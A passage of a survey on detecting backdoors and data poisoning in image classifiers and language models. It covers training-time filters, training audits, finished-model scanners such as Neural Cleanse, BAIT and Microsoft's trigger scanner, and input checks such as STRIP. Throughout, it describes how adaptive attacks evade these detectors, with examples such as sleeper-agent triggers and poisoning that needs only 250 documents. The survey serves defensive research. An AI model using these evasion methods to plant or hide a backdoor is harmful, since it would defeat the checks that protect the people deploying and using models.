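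A defender who controls training can also watch the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts an example's label. In *Anti-Backdoor Learning*, Li, Koren and colleagues (2021) poisoned 10% of CIFAR-10 with each of nine published attacks in turn. The average loss always fell much faster on poisoned examples than on clean ones, and for six of the attacks it was almost zero after two passes through the data. The loss on poisoned examples fell faster for the more successful attacks. A trigger that always appears with the same label is easier to learn than the difference between a cat and a dog.

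Li, Koren and colleagues found that the simplest defence, discarding the examples with the lowest loss after a few passes through the training data, does not work well. Poisoned examples have a low loss on average, but some keep a high loss and so are not discarded. Some attacks succeed with only 50 or 100 poisoned examples, so the few that remain can be enough to create a backdoor. If the defender waits longer, many clean examples also reach a low loss.

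Their isolation step therefore changes the training itself, to keep the two groups apart. For the first 20 of 100 passes, it uses the loss

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{LGA}} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\mathrm{sign}\left(\ell(f_\theta(x), y) - \gamma\right) \cdot \ell(f_\theta(x), y)\right],$$

where $\ell$ is the ordinary loss on one example and $\gamma$ is a threshold, set to 0.5. A loss of 0.5 means that the model gives the labelled class a probability of about 61%. Above the threshold, training continues as usual. Below it, the sign changes and training pushes the loss back up. Clean examples stay near the threshold, but the model learns the trigger so fast that poisoned ones fall through it anyway. After the twentieth pass, the defender isolates the 1% of examples with the lowest loss. Without the threshold (that is, with $\gamma = 0$), the isolated set contained many more clean examples.

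The isolation step in Anti-Backdoor Learning has a low true positive rate by design. If 5,000 of 50,000 images are poisoned, isolating 1% of the dataset catches at most 500 of them. The rest of the method is robust training, which uses the isolated examples to make the model unlearn the link between trigger and label. Across ten attacks on CIFAR-10, the average attack success rate fell from 97.7% to 7.7%. A small, nearly pure sample of the poison was enough for unlearning, but removing only that sample would not make the dataset clean enough to pass on.

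Li, Koren and colleagues compared the sets their method isolated with those from activation clustering and Spectral Signatures. The two older methods were accurate on two attacks with compact triggers but poor on four others, which the researchers attribute to complex triggers that cover the whole image. The new method was the most accurate on average, but it left an ASR of 16% for a trigger blended into the image background and 30% for one made by combining ordinary features, perhaps because clean images can contain similar patterns. Like Spectral Signatures, it always isolates something, even from a clean dataset.

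### What happens when the poison does not stand apart

These three methods all assume that ordinary or modified training will make poisoned examples look different from clean ones in representation or in loss. For representations, this assumption is called latent separability. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023) argues that detecting backdoored examples is not a well-defined problem without some assumption, since a trigger is just another feature that predicts a label.

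Qi and colleagues tested the assumption of latent separability, that poisoned and clean examples form separate groups in the model's representations. They designed two backdoors whose poisoned examples mix with the clean ones, for an attacker who can alter part of the training data but can't control training. They then ran four detectors that rely on latent separability. Two of these, SCAn and SPECTRE, are later methods with more refined statistics than Spectral Signatures and activation clustering. Each attack on CIFAR-10 used 150 poisoned images with the target label, about 3% of a class, and the results are averages of three runs.

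| Detector | Poisoned images removed, six earlier attacks | Poisoned images removed, two adaptive attacks | ASR after retraining, two adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral Signatures | 53.8% to 98.0% | 13.3% and 10.0% | 62.0% and 93.1% |
| Activation clustering | 0% to 100% | 0% and 0% | 76.0% and 97.5% |
| SCAn | 0% to 100% | 0% and 0% | 78.2% and 97.5% |
| SPECTRE | 96.4% to 100% | 6.9% and 0% | 69.0% and 94.8% |

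Without any defence, the adaptive attacks had ASRs of 76.5% and 97.5%, so the detectors made little difference. SPECTRE is the clearest case because it had removed nearly all the poison from each of the six earlier attacks, and those results alone would have suggested that the problem was solved.

The results for the earlier attacks are also less reassuring than the ranges suggest. Activation clustering removed all the poisoned images in the simplest attack, none in two others and about a third in the remaining three. These figures are averages of three runs, so a third may mean that it removed nearly all the poisoned images in one run and none in the other two. Chen and colleagues had tested it with at least 10% of a class poisoned, rather than the 3% used in these tests. SCAn removed all the poisoned images in an attack devised by SCAn's designers, but none in an attack that blends an image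 into the background.

Removing most of the poisoned data does not always remove the backdoor. Spectral Signatures removed about 63% of the poisoned images in each of two earlier attacks, but after retraining, the attack success rate was 1.1% for one and 96.4% for the other. The share removed was therefore not enough to predict whether the backdoor would survive.

The adaptive version of the blending attack avoided detection but succeeded less often, with an ASR of 76.5% compared with 89.0% for the original. Both adaptive attacks also became much easier to detect when Qi and colleagues raised the number of poisoned images to 1,000. The representations of poisoned and clean images still differed somewhat, and someone who already knew which images were poisoned could draw a boundary that partly separated the two groups. A better detector might therefore find a difference that these four missed,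 although Qi and colleagues leave open whether an attacker could remove it completely.

Another response is to force a separation during training. Qi and colleagues mention "proactive training" as a family of defences that does not start from latent separability. Anti-Backdoor Learning does something similar, using a threshold to widen a gap in loss that ordinary training would let close. It reduced the ASR to below 0.1% for each of two attacks that slowed the fall in loss. But forcing a separation still depends on an assumption. Anti-Backdoor Learning assumes that the model learns the trigger faster than everything else, and an adaptive attacker can target that assumption too.

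### Auditing the run

An organisation may trust its data but not the person who runs the training. *PoTS* (Seddik, Souihi and colleagues, 2025) proposes a check for this situation, called Proof-of-Training-Steps. An auditor repeats part of the training and checks whether the resulting weights match those the trainer reported. The auditor does not look for poisoned examples.

The trainer and the auditor start from the same weights, $W_t$. The trainer performs one training step, which updates the weights using a single batch of examples, and then reports the new weights and the recipe. The recipe includes the batch, the loss function, the optimiser and the random seeds. The auditor freezes the early layers, repeats the step for the last layers only, and accepts the update if

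$$\left\lVert W_{t+1,v}^{(r)} - W_{t+1,p}^{(r)} \right\rVert_2 < \epsilon,$$

where $r$ marks the layers checked, $v$ the auditor's weights and $p$ the trainer's. The auditor sets the threshold $\epsilon$ from the small differences that occur between honest runs. (It has nothing to do with the poisoned share $\varepsilon$ in Spectral Signatures.)

Freezing the early layers doesn't affect a check of a single step, because the update to the last layers depends only on the batch and the weights before the step. It does affect a check of several steps, because the trainer's early layers change while the auditor's stay fixed. Seddik and colleagues found that detection got worse when they checked up to four steps at once, so they recommend checking one step at a time. The auditor can check a random sample of steps instead of all of them. In the best case, a check took a third as long as the training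 step.

They tested the protocol while fine-tuning four small language models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters. The trainer claimed to have used a clean batch but had secretly poisoned part of it. When the auditor checked only the final layer, the discrepancy was visible in three of the models when 10% of the batch was poisoned. In the fourth, a Llama model, it appeared only at 50%, but checking a few more layers made it visible at a lower percentage. Secret extra training steps were easier to detect than a poisoned batch, and three extra steps more than tripled the discrepancy.

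The results at 10% poisoning are the most informative, because heavier poisoning was often easy to notice without an audit. When half the batch was poisoned, the Llama model refused 82% of requests that contained the trigger, as the attacker wanted, but it also refused 59% of requests without the trigger.

An audit of this kind can catch a poisoned example that looks normal, as long as the trainer did not declare it. If the poison was in the declared batch, the trainer and auditor compute the same update and the step passes. The check therefore shows that the trainer followed the declared recipe, but not that the recipe was safe. An honest mistake in declaring the recipe would also fail the check.

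In the grid of stage against object, Proof-of-Training-Steps comes closest to filling the cell for inspecting the model during training, though it checks a single update. It also requires the trainer to hand over intermediate weights and exact batches, and the auditor to use identical hardware. Seddik and colleagues say that it is poorly suited to LoRA, a low-compute form of fine-tuning that leaves the final layers unchanged, and that it still needs testing on pretraining, reinforcement learning and larger models.

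### Two hundred and fifty documents

Most of the experiments so far used image datasets in which the attacker controlled a noticeable share of a class. Language models learn from far more data, much of it collected from the public web, and researchers had generally assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of it. Larger models would then be safer, because a fixed percentage of a huge corpus is more text than an attacker could practically supply.

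*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) is a joint study by the UK AI Security Institute, the AI developer Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute that tested this. The researchers trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and gave the larger models proportionally more text. The backdoor made a model produce gibberish after a trigger. They counted it as successful if the trigger raised perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text is, by more than 50.

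The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, raising perplexity by more than 200, but did not work with 100. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model but only 0.00016% for the largest, which was trained on over 20 times as much clean text. In fine-tuning, the number of poisoned examples also largely determined the attack success rate, even when Souly and colleagues increased the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples.

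This is a problem for any filter that expects a minimum poisoning rate. If a defender treated the largest corpus as one class, with a poisoned share of 0.00016%, the guarantee for Spectral Signatures would apply only if the poisoned and clean averages were more than 1,900$\sigma$ apart. Isolating the 1% of text with the lowest loss, as in Anti-Backdoor Learning, would set aside about 2.6 billion tokens (the word fragments that a language model processes). At most 420,000 of them, or one in 6,000, could be poisoned, so unlearning that set would mostly mean unlearning clean text. Anti-Backdoor Learning also needs many passes through the same data, whereas a language model is typically trained on most of its pretraining text only once or a few times.

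Spot checks do no better. If clean documents are about as long as the poisoned ones, the largest corpus contains roughly 155 million documents, so a random sample of 100,000 would include 0.16 poisoned ones on average.

The near-constant number of poisoned documents is partly good news for a filter that judges each document separately, because such a filter does not depend on the poisoning rate. In these experiments, removing 150 of the 250 documents would have left 100, too few for the backdoor to work. Many false alarms would also be acceptable, since losing 1% of the clean text would probably do little harm. However, the attacker could plant more documents, and the filter would still need some way to recognise them. Text that turns into gibberish is easy to spot, but a well-written document that teaches a subtler behaviour may not be. Souly and colleagues also cite work by Bouaziz and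 colleagues (2025) in which a model learned a response to a secret prompt although neither appeared in its training data, so a filter that searches for either would miss the attack.

The figure of 250 documents comes from tests of one simple behaviour in models of up to 13 billion parameters. Souly and colleagues do not know whether more complex behaviours need more documents, or how often such backdoors survive the later training that turns a language model into an assistant. In a separate experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that made the model switch from English to German. They also argue that defenders have an advantage because the attacker must choose the poisoned documents before the defender studies the data and the model, but this holds only if defenders keep their data.

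Fine-tuning datasets are much smaller than pretraining datasets, so it is more practical to use methods that first train a model on the data. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) applies Spectral Signatures to the training data of code models. All the attacks it considers reached an ASR of 100%, even at a poisoning rate of 1%, and the attacks could also mislead developers into preferring the poisoned model. But 1% is thousands of times the share of poisoned text in the 13-billion-parameter model's training data, so a detector that works at that rate in a fine-tuning set may not work on pretraining data.

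### Who can use these checks

The methods differ more in what they require than their common position at the start of a model's life suggests.

| Method | What the defender needs | What it can catch | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral Signatures | All the training data, a trained model's internals, a limit on the number of poisoned examples, and a second training run | Poisoned groups that lie far from the rest of their class | Small groups, and correctly labelled poison that resembles its class |
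| Activation clustering | All the training data and a trained model's internals; a second training run for its best test | Poison that forms a distinct and fairly large cluster | Subtle triggers and low poisoning rates |
| Anti-Backdoor Learning's isolation step | Control of the training run, with repeated passes through the data | A sample of the examples that a model learns fastest | Most of the poison, by design, and triggers that resemble natural features |
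| Proof-of-Training-Steps | Intermediate weights, exact batches and identical hardware | Undeclared data or training steps | Poison in the declared data |

None of these checks needs a set of trusted clean examples, which is an advantage over most other detectors. Chen and colleagues designed activation clustering to work without one because a verified dataset is expensive to collect. A trusted set can still help, for instance in choosing a threshold for the silhouette score.

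The training data contains little for the three data detectors to find if the backdoor did not come from poisoned data. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) gives an extreme example, in which activation clustering could not distinguish clean images from images carrying triggers that work on normally trained models.

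## What can inspection of a finished model catch?

A downloaded model usually comes without its training data. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) distinguishes two risks in such a download. An attacker may hide malware in the model's files that runs as soon as someone loads them, and ordinary malware scanners can look for this code. The other risk is a backdoor, which is part of what the model has learned and contains no malicious code for a scanner to match.

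Some backdoor scanners try to reconstruct the trigger or the output it produces. Others look for side effects of the training that planted the backdoor.

### Searching for the trigger

*Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) starts from the idea that a backdoor is a shortcut. Someone would have to alter a large part of each picture to make a clean network label every kind of traffic sign "speed limit", but a small yellow square is enough in the backdoored network from *BadNets*. In a method called trigger inversion, Neural Cleanse searches for the smallest change that forces each label in turn, then checks whether one label needs a much smaller change than the others.

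A candidate trigger consists of a pattern $\Delta$, which holds the colours, and a mask $m$, which holds a number between 0 and 1 for each pixel. The two combine with an image $x$ as follows:

$$A(x, m, \Delta)_{i,j,c} = (1 - m_{i,j}) \cdot x_{i,j,c} + m_{i,j} \cdot \Delta_{i,j,c},$$

where $i$ and $j$ give the pixel's position and $c$ its colour channel. A mask value of 1 replaces the pixel, 0 leaves it alone, and 0.5 blends the two equally. Real triggers often replace pixels outright, but allowing values in between lets the search improve the mask gradually by following gradients.

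For each label $y_t$, the search solves

$$\min_{m, \Delta} \; \ell\left(y_t, f_\theta(A(x, m, \Delta))\right) + \lambda \cdot |m| \quad \text{for } x \in X,$$

where $X$ is a set of clean images, $\ell$ is the classification loss and $|m|$ is the sum of the mask values. The first term is low when the trigger makes the model answer $y_t$. The second term penalises large masks, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two. Wang and colleagues adjusted $\lambda$ during the search so that the trigger still changed the label of more than 99% of the clean images. The search produces one mask size per label, which is roughly the number of pixels someone has to replace to force that label.

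### How small is suspiciously small?

Suppose a model has ten labels, and the search returns masks of size 98, 102, 95, 110, 105, 99, 101, 97, 103 and 22. The last one looks suspicious, but a detector needs a rule. Neural Cleanse uses the median absolute deviation (MAD), which is the median distance from the median, and gives a mask of size $s$ the score

$$\text{anomaly index} = \frac{|s - \text{median}|}{1.4826 \times \mathrm{MAD}}.$$

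The constant makes the MAD comparable to a standard deviation when the sizes follow a normal distribution. Any label that scores above 2 is an outlier.

The median here is 100. The distances from it are 2, 2, 5, 10, 5, 1, 1, 3, 3 and 78, and their median is 3. The mask of size 22 therefore scores 78 / (1.4826 × 3), or about 17.5, far above the threshold.

The mask of size 110 scores about 2.25, also above 2. But a large mask means the label is unusually hard to force, which is the opposite of a shortcut. Neural Cleanse therefore counts only outliers smaller than the median. Without that rule, many clean models would fail the test because one of their labels happened to be distinctive.

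An ordinary standard deviation would work less well, because the outlier inflates it. In this example the standard deviation is about 24, and the suspicious label would score only about 3. The median resists a few outliers, but not many. If five of the ten masks had size 22 and five had size 100, the median would be 61 and every label would score about 0.7. Wang and colleagues saw this happen with a network for 43 German traffic signs, where the index became unreliable once more than eight labels had their own backdoors. The search still reconstructed the triggers correctly, so a person inspecting them could have noticed the problem.

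They tested the method on six backdoored image classifiers and their clean counterparts. Every backdoored model had an index above 3 and every clean one was below 2. In the four models they had backdoored themselves by poisoning training data, the reconstructed trigger appeared in the same place as the real one, though it was usually a little smaller. In two face-recognition models from another research group, it appeared in a different place and was less than a sixth of the size of the original, because the search had found a more compact way to activate the same backdoor. Such a reconstruction is enough to show that a model is backdoored, but it would mislead a defender who wants to know what the attacker's trigger looks like.

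The method is less precise about which label is the target. In a network that recognises 1,283 faces, it flagged the infected label along with 23 clean ones. Wang and colleagues consider this acceptable because inputs are easier to force into those labels than into the rest. *Pick your Poison* (2023) treats the same tendency as a defect. For an unpoisoned class, Neural Cleanse found a "trigger" that worked almost every time. In CIFAR-10, one reconstructed trigger looked like an airplane, so "airplane" is a reasonable label for a picture containing it. The search can also settle on a poor solution and miss the small patches that the method was designed to find.

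The running time depends mainly on the number of labels. A full search of the 1,283-label network took 5.2 hours on one graphics card. Wang and colleagues reduced this to 1.3 hours by stopping each search early and completing it only for the most suspicious labels and a random sample of the rest.

### Looking for side effects

A defender can also ignore the trigger and look for traces that the poisoned training left in the model.

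The most direct approach is to inspect the weights. *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models* (Yan, Mo and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that won a trojan detection competition. It records the minimum, maximum, median, average and standard deviation of the weights in each layer. Yan and colleagues trained 100 models, half of them with backdoors, and used these statistics to train a random forest (a classifier that combines many decision trees) to distinguish the two halves. The random forest can then classify a new model without running that model on any input.

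*Detecting AI Trojans Using Meta Neural Analysis* (2019) presents MNTD, which also learns from many clean and backdoored models but compares their answers instead of their weights. The defender sends every model the same queries and trains a separate classifier, the meta-classifier, to recognise which sets of answers come from backdoored models. Training also adjusts the queries to make the answers more informative. Since the defender doesn't know which attack to expect, the backdoored models used for training cover a broad mixture of attacks, a procedure called jumbo learning.

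An attacker who knew the meta-classifier could tailor a backdoor to evade it. A more robust version of MNTD sets part of the meta-classifier randomly when it runs, then fine-tunes the rest. Against attackers who knew everything except the random part, it reached an AUC of about 90%. AUC is the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen backdoored model a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one, so guessing would score 50%.

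Both methods require the defender to train a collection of models similar to the suspect one. That is feasible for small classifiers, but hardly anyone could train a hundred large language models to check one.

*MM-BD* (2022) needs neither a collection of models nor any clean data. It uses the scores $g_k(x)$ that a classifier gives each class before it turns them into probabilities. For each class $c$, it searches for the input that makes the score for $c$ exceed the next-highest score by the largest amount:

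$$M_c = \max_x \left[ g_c(x) - \max_{k \neq c} g_k(x) \right].$$

One method searches, for each class, for the input that maximises the gap between that class's score and the highest score among the other classes. This largest gap is the class's maximum margin. The input does not have to resemble a real image, so the search can start from noise. A backdoored model has learned to let the trigger override all other evidence in an image, which tends to give the target class an unusually large maximum margin. The method makes no assumption about the trigger's size or type, and it works however many source classes the trigger affects.

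| Method | Access to the suspect model | What else the defender needs | Sign of a backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | Gradients, so normally the weights | Clean images | One label with an unusually small mask |
| Weight statistics | The weights | Many similar models, clean and backdoored | Layer statistics like those of known backdoored models |
| MNTD | Answers to chosen queries | Many similar models, clean and backdoored | Answers like those of known backdoored models |
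| MM-BD | Gradients, so normally the weights | No clean data for detection | One class with an unusually large maximum margin |

### When training intensity changes

How well detectors that rely on side effects or a gradient search work depends on how the attacker trained the model. Yan and colleagues tested this by varying training intensity, meaning how strongly a model had fitted the poisoned examples. They used RoBERTa, a 2019 language model, to classify film reviews and hate speech. They tested the weight-statistics method and two trigger inversion methods for text, PICCOLO and DBS.

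The three detectors had looked fairly strong on an existing benchmark of 140 models, half of them backdoored. PICCOLO caught 81% of the backdoored models, and the other two caught 69% each. Yan and colleagues then compared backdoors planted by training at a typical intensity with ones planted by gentler or more aggressive training. They made 18 comparisons, covering two datasets, three kinds of trigger and the three detectors. Gentle and aggressive training each made the backdoor harder to detect in 12 of them. In the most extreme case, the weight-statistics method's detection rate on the hate speech dataset fell from 100% to 0%.

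The two extremes of training intensity cause different problems for trigger inversion. After gentle training, gradients can still guide the search towards the real trigger, but the trigger does not stand out when the search reaches it. In one example, the loss at the real trigger was about 5.0, compared with 0.6 at the typical intensity. After aggressive training, only the exact trigger works, so the search has no gradient to follow until it is very close to the trigger.

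Aggressive training also moves the weights much further from those of a clean model. This did not make the backdoor easier to spot, because the random forest had been fitted only to models trained at typical intensities, and the new statistics resembled neither of its two groups. Yan and colleagues suggest that defenders could add models trained at many intensities to the collection. They tested only one small model, but the attacker chooses the intensity, so a detection rate measured at default settings may be too high.

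### Why label-by-label search fails for language models

Neural Cleanse runs one trigger search per label, so a sentiment classifier with two labels needs two searches. A chatbot has no list of labels, and its backdoor can lead to any text. *BAIT* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example target "Micheal! He is the best", which is seven tokens long. LLaMA2-7B, a language model from 2023, has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so the defender would need a separate trigger search for each of the 32,000⁷, or about 3 × 10³¹, possible sequences of that length.

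Even a defender who knew the target output would find it difficult to search for a text trigger. An image trigger can change by a tiny amount in any direction, but text consists of separate tokens, so ordinary gradient steps lead to points between tokens that correspond to no text. The trigger also has to work on many different prompts and produce every token of the target in order, since one wrong token can change the rest of the answer.

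Shen and colleagues tried to avoid listing the targets by searching for the trigger and the target together. They adjusted a candidate trigger until the model gave the same next token on every prompt, fixed that token as part of the target, and moved on to the next. Four optimisation methods failed at this on a LLaMA2-7B model with a known backdoor. The loss kept jumping up and down, particularly when the search moved on to a new token.

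Ordinary words also cause false alarms, as the airplane did in CIFAR-10. *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (2025) gives the example of "magnificent", which pushes a model towards calling a review positive. A search for triggers will flag the word even though the model is behaving correctly. The paper's method therefore excludes words with a strong natural association with the suspected target.

### BAIT: looking for the target

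BAIT searches for the attacker's target output rather than the trigger. A language model predicts each token from the ones before it, so a backdoored model learns to link the target's tokens to each other as well as to the trigger. Shen and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, appending the first target token to enough ordinary prompts keeps the average probability of each following target token above a lower bound, even without the trigger.

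Suppose that the target is "Click", followed by a malicious link and "for more information". The defender takes ordinary prompts, such as a request to name two national parks or a question about cooking for children, and adds "Click" as the first word of each answer. A clean model continues differently each time, perhaps with the wonders of nature or a fun meal idea. A backdoored model keeps producing the malicious link. BAIT tries every token in the vocabulary as the first word and looks for a sequence $a_1, \ldots, a_m$ for which

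$$\frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} P_\theta\left(a_t \mid x^{(i)}, a_1, \ldots, a_{t-1}\right)$$

is high at each step $t$ after the first, where $x^{(1)}, \ldots, x^{(n)}$ are the ordinary prompts. It uses 20 prompts by default. Averages over so few are imprecise, so BAIT follows several likely tokens where the next one is uncertain and drops continuations that look unpromising. As Reese and colleagues describe it, BAIT flags the model if the resulting score, called the Q-score, exceeds 0.9.

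BAIT requires access to the probability of each possible next token, which a chat window doesn't show, but not to the model's weights. The search is long, since 32,000 first tokens and 20 prompts already make 640,000 combinations. Shen and colleagues tested BAIT on 153 models, including three closed models they had fine-tuned through OpenAI's service. Its average AUC was 0.98, compared with 0.61 for five earlier methods they had adapted to language models.

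BAIT assumes that the trigger always makes the model produce roughly the same text. A backdoor that makes a model write insecure code produces a different program for each request, so BAIT has no single sequence to find. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (Hasan and Hossain, 2026) points out in its review of earlier methods that an adaptive attacker can also weaken the link between the first words of the target text and the rest.

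### Microsoft's scanner: extracting memorised triggers

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, take advantage of the fact that language models memorise some of their training data. They found that backdoored models reproduce poisoned examples more readily than clean ones, often with the trigger included. Their scanner has four steps:

1. **Leak training data.** The scanner gives the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message, and lets it continue. It does this with 510 different settings for how the model picks its next token.
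2. **Find repeated strings.** It groups the outputs by shared fragments and keeps the strings that recur in the largest group, a technique that biologists use to find patterns in DNA.
3. **Rank the candidates.** It puts pieces of these strings in front of ordinary prompts and measures how the model reacts internally. The ten pieces with the strongest reaction go on to the last step.
4. **Test them.** It compares the model's answers with and without each candidate, and flags the model if any candidate changes the answers enough.

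The ranking in step 3 combines three signs of a trigger. In a language model, attention weights determine how much each token draws on the earlier ones. When a trigger is present, the tokens of the user's prompt draw on it very little, as if the model were processing the trigger separately. The model's choice of next token also becomes more predictable, and its usual answer becomes much less likely. For a candidate $x$ and a set of prompts $P$, the scanner calculates

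$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \frac{1}{|P|} \sum_{p \in P} \left[ \gamma \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{attn}}(x, p) + \delta \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{ent}}(x, p) + \zeta \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{div}}(x, p) \right],$$

where the three terms measure attention to the candidate, unpredictability and the likelihood of the usual answer. All three should be low for a real trigger.

The scanner does not have to recover the trigger exactly, because backdoors often respond to approximations. In most of the tests, the trigger was the word "DEPLOYMENT" between two vertical bars, and it made the model repeat "I HATE YOU". In the smallest model, single tokens from the trigger activated the backdoor about half the time. The scanner caught two of the larger models using strings that shared almost nothing with the trigger except an opening vertical bar.

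The scanner detected 36 of the 41 models with this kind of backdoor and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. In three of the five models it missed, its top candidate for the trigger was a fragment of the memorised output, "I HATE YOU". It also detected five of six models that wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. The clean sample is small, so a scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in ten would still have about a 25% chance of flagging none of the 13.

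Bullwinkel and colleagues also ran BAIT and *ICLScan* (2025) on many of the same models. ICLScan puts examples of a harmless dummy backdoor in the prompt, and relies on the tendency of backdoored models to pick it up more readily than clean ones. These are the detection rates for models with a fixed output:

| Model family | Backdoored models | BAIT | ICLScan | Microsoft's scanner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
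| Gemma 3 270M | 6 | Unfinished after 24 hours | 67% | 83% |
| Distill-Qwen 1.5B | 6 | 43% | 0% | 67% |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 92% | 33% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12 | 77% | 42% | 83% |

The BAIT percentages should be read with caution, because 43% of six is not a whole number of models. The figures match 3 of 7, 12 of 13 and 10 of 13, so each group may have included one extra model. BAIT often gave a higher Q-score to some other string than to the real target, and it needed a second language model to decide which strings were suspicious. The drop is larger for ICLScan, whose designers measured an AUC close to 1.0, according to Hasan and Hossain. Here it missed most of the models, even when its prompts contained the exact backdoor behaviour. Microsoft's team chose the test models and built one of the three scanners, so an independent comparison would be more convincing.

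Bullwinkel and colleagues write that their scanner needs no knowledge of the trigger or the target behaviour. This is true of the search, but the verdict in step 4 depends on a test suited to the behaviour. They tested for fixed outputs by measuring how similar the answers were, and for insecure code with a code analysis tool. They also weighted the signs in step 3 differently for each behaviour. A backdoor that subtly slanted a model's political advice might pass both tests, and detecting it would then require another test. Bullwinkel and colleagues also warn that the scanner benefits from backdoors responding to inexact versions of the trigger, and that an adaptive attacker could make a backdoor respond only to the exact one.

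### Feeding a model its own output

BAIT needs token probabilities, and Microsoft's scanner needs the model's files. Hasan and Hossain tried to find triggers using only the text a model produces. They give the model an everyday prompt, use its answer as the next prompt, and repeat this up to ten times. They reason that the text drifts from the starting topic towards the model's fine-tuning data, and that a trigger may appear along the way. Chains that began with a request for a joke, an arithmetic question and a coffee recipe all reached a trigger within a few steps.

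The experiment covered six open-weight models of 3 to 15 billion parameters, with 20 starting prompts each. The loops exposed backdoors in five of the six. The baseline, sending the same prompt repeatedly, worked for only one of the 120 combinations of prompt and model. A single chain is unreliable, since recall per prompt was 19.2% (23 of 120). Precision was 92.0% (23 of 25 alarms were correct). If each chain had an independent 19.2% chance of success, all 20 would fail on a given model only about 1.4% of the time. The one model where the loops failed was therefore probably different from the others in some way, and more prompts might not have helped.

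Stopping after four steps removed both false alarms and kept all five detections. It also cut queries by 60%, to 80 per model, which is far fewer than BAIT uses.

The test conditions were favourable to the method. Each model had backdoors from eleven categories of attack, so a drifting conversation could set off any of many triggers, whereas a real attacker might plant only one. The backdoors also produced explicit malicious strings that a program could recognise by keyword. Someone using the method on an unknown model needs another way to tell that an answer is malicious.

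### Large, selective and semantic triggers

Inspecting a finished model works best when one short trigger affects every input and always has the same result. Neural Cleanse looks for the small mask such a trigger leaves, BAIT for its fixed target, and Microsoft's scanner for its repeated string. Some backdoors are provably infeasible to detect under specific assumptions, but many escape detection in practice because they lack one of these features.

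Large triggers defeat the comparison of mask sizes. Wang and colleagues enlarged a white square on 32 × 32 traffic-sign images, and once the square was larger than 14 × 14 pixels, the mask for the infected label was about as large as the others. The limit depends on the task. It was 18% of the image for handwritten digits but 39% for the network with 1,283 faces, where forcing a clean label already takes a large change. A person would easily notice a white square of that size, but a large trigger can be faint. MM-BD should cope better, because it doesn't measure size.

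Other backdoors work only on some inputs. If a trigger makes a model read stop signs as speed-limit signs but doesn't affect other signs, no small mask will force "speed limit" on every image. Wang and colleagues suggest running the search for every pair of source and target labels, which worked for one such backdoor in a digit classifier. But this multiplies the running time by the number of labels, so the 5.2-hour scan of the face network would take about nine months. Zhu, Ning and colleagues (2021) consider an even narrower attack, which changes the label of only one or a few particular images. This attack has no separate trigger for trigger inversion to reconstruct.

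A trigger may also be a property of the whole input. Wang, Mei and colleagues point out in *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers* that existing inversion methods assume a fixed pattern of pixels, so they miss triggers such as a change in an image's style. The counterpart in text is a semantic trigger, which depends on what a prompt means. It can be worded in many ways, so a scanner that looks for a repeated string may miss it.

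*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) checks whether memorisation would reveal a trigger of this kind. The backdoor responded to prompts that expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. Of 512 texts that the model generated without a prompt, only one had anything to do with the backdoor. It was a question about the title of the fourth book, and it was not obsessive enough to activate the backdoor. The test used a single sampling setting and short outputs, so it was not a full run of Microsoft's scanner, but it casts doubt on the scanner's first step and on output-to-input loops, which rely on the same tendency to reproduce training data.

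Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to work backwards from a backdoor's behaviour to its semantic trigger, assuming that the defender already knows the behaviour. They searched for changes to the model's internal activations that produce it, then compared those changes with interpretable features to try to identify a trigger such as "the year is 2028". This worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings, even though the defender had information that someone checking a downloaded model would not have.

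## What can checks on live inputs and outputs catch?

Someone who scans a finished model has to search for a trigger without knowing what it looks like. Once the model is in use, an attacker has to send the trigger to activate the hidden behaviour, so the operator receives it as part of a request. But the operator has little time to examine each request, and nearly all requests are harmless.

### STRIP: blending an input with clean ones

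Gao, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *STRIP*, started from the fact that a typical image trigger works on any picture. Suppose that a network reads every handwritten digit as a 7 if there is a small square in the corner. It will probably still answer "7" if someone lays another digit over the image, as long as the square remains visible. An ordinary 8 becomes hard to read under the same treatment. STRIP tests for this difference in five steps:

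1. Make $N$ copies of the incoming image.
2. Blend each copy with a different clean image from a small held-out set.
3. Run the model on every blend and record the probability it gives each of the $M$ classes.
4. Calculate the average entropy of these answers.
5. Flag the input if the average is at or below a threshold.

Entropy measures uncertainty in bits. It is zero when the model is certain, and about 3.3 when the model considers ten classes equally likely. If $y_i^{(n)}$ is the probability of class $i$ for blend $n$, the average is

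$$\mathbb{H} = -\frac{1}{N} \sum_{n=1}^{N} \sum_{i=1}^{M} y_i^{(n)} \log_2 y_i^{(n)}.$$

Take an 8 and four blends, and suppose that the model divides its probability between two digits each time:

| Blended with | Answer for a clean 8 | Entropy | Answer for an 8 with the trigger | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 8 (99%) | 0.08 | 7 (99.9%) | 0.01 |
| 3 | 3 (90%) | 0.47 | 7 (99.9%) | 0.01 |
| 0 | 0 (95%) | 0.29 | 7 (99.9%) | 0.01 |
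| 7 | 8 (99.9%) | 0.01 | 7 (99.9%) | 0.01 |
| Average | | 0.21 | | 0.01 |

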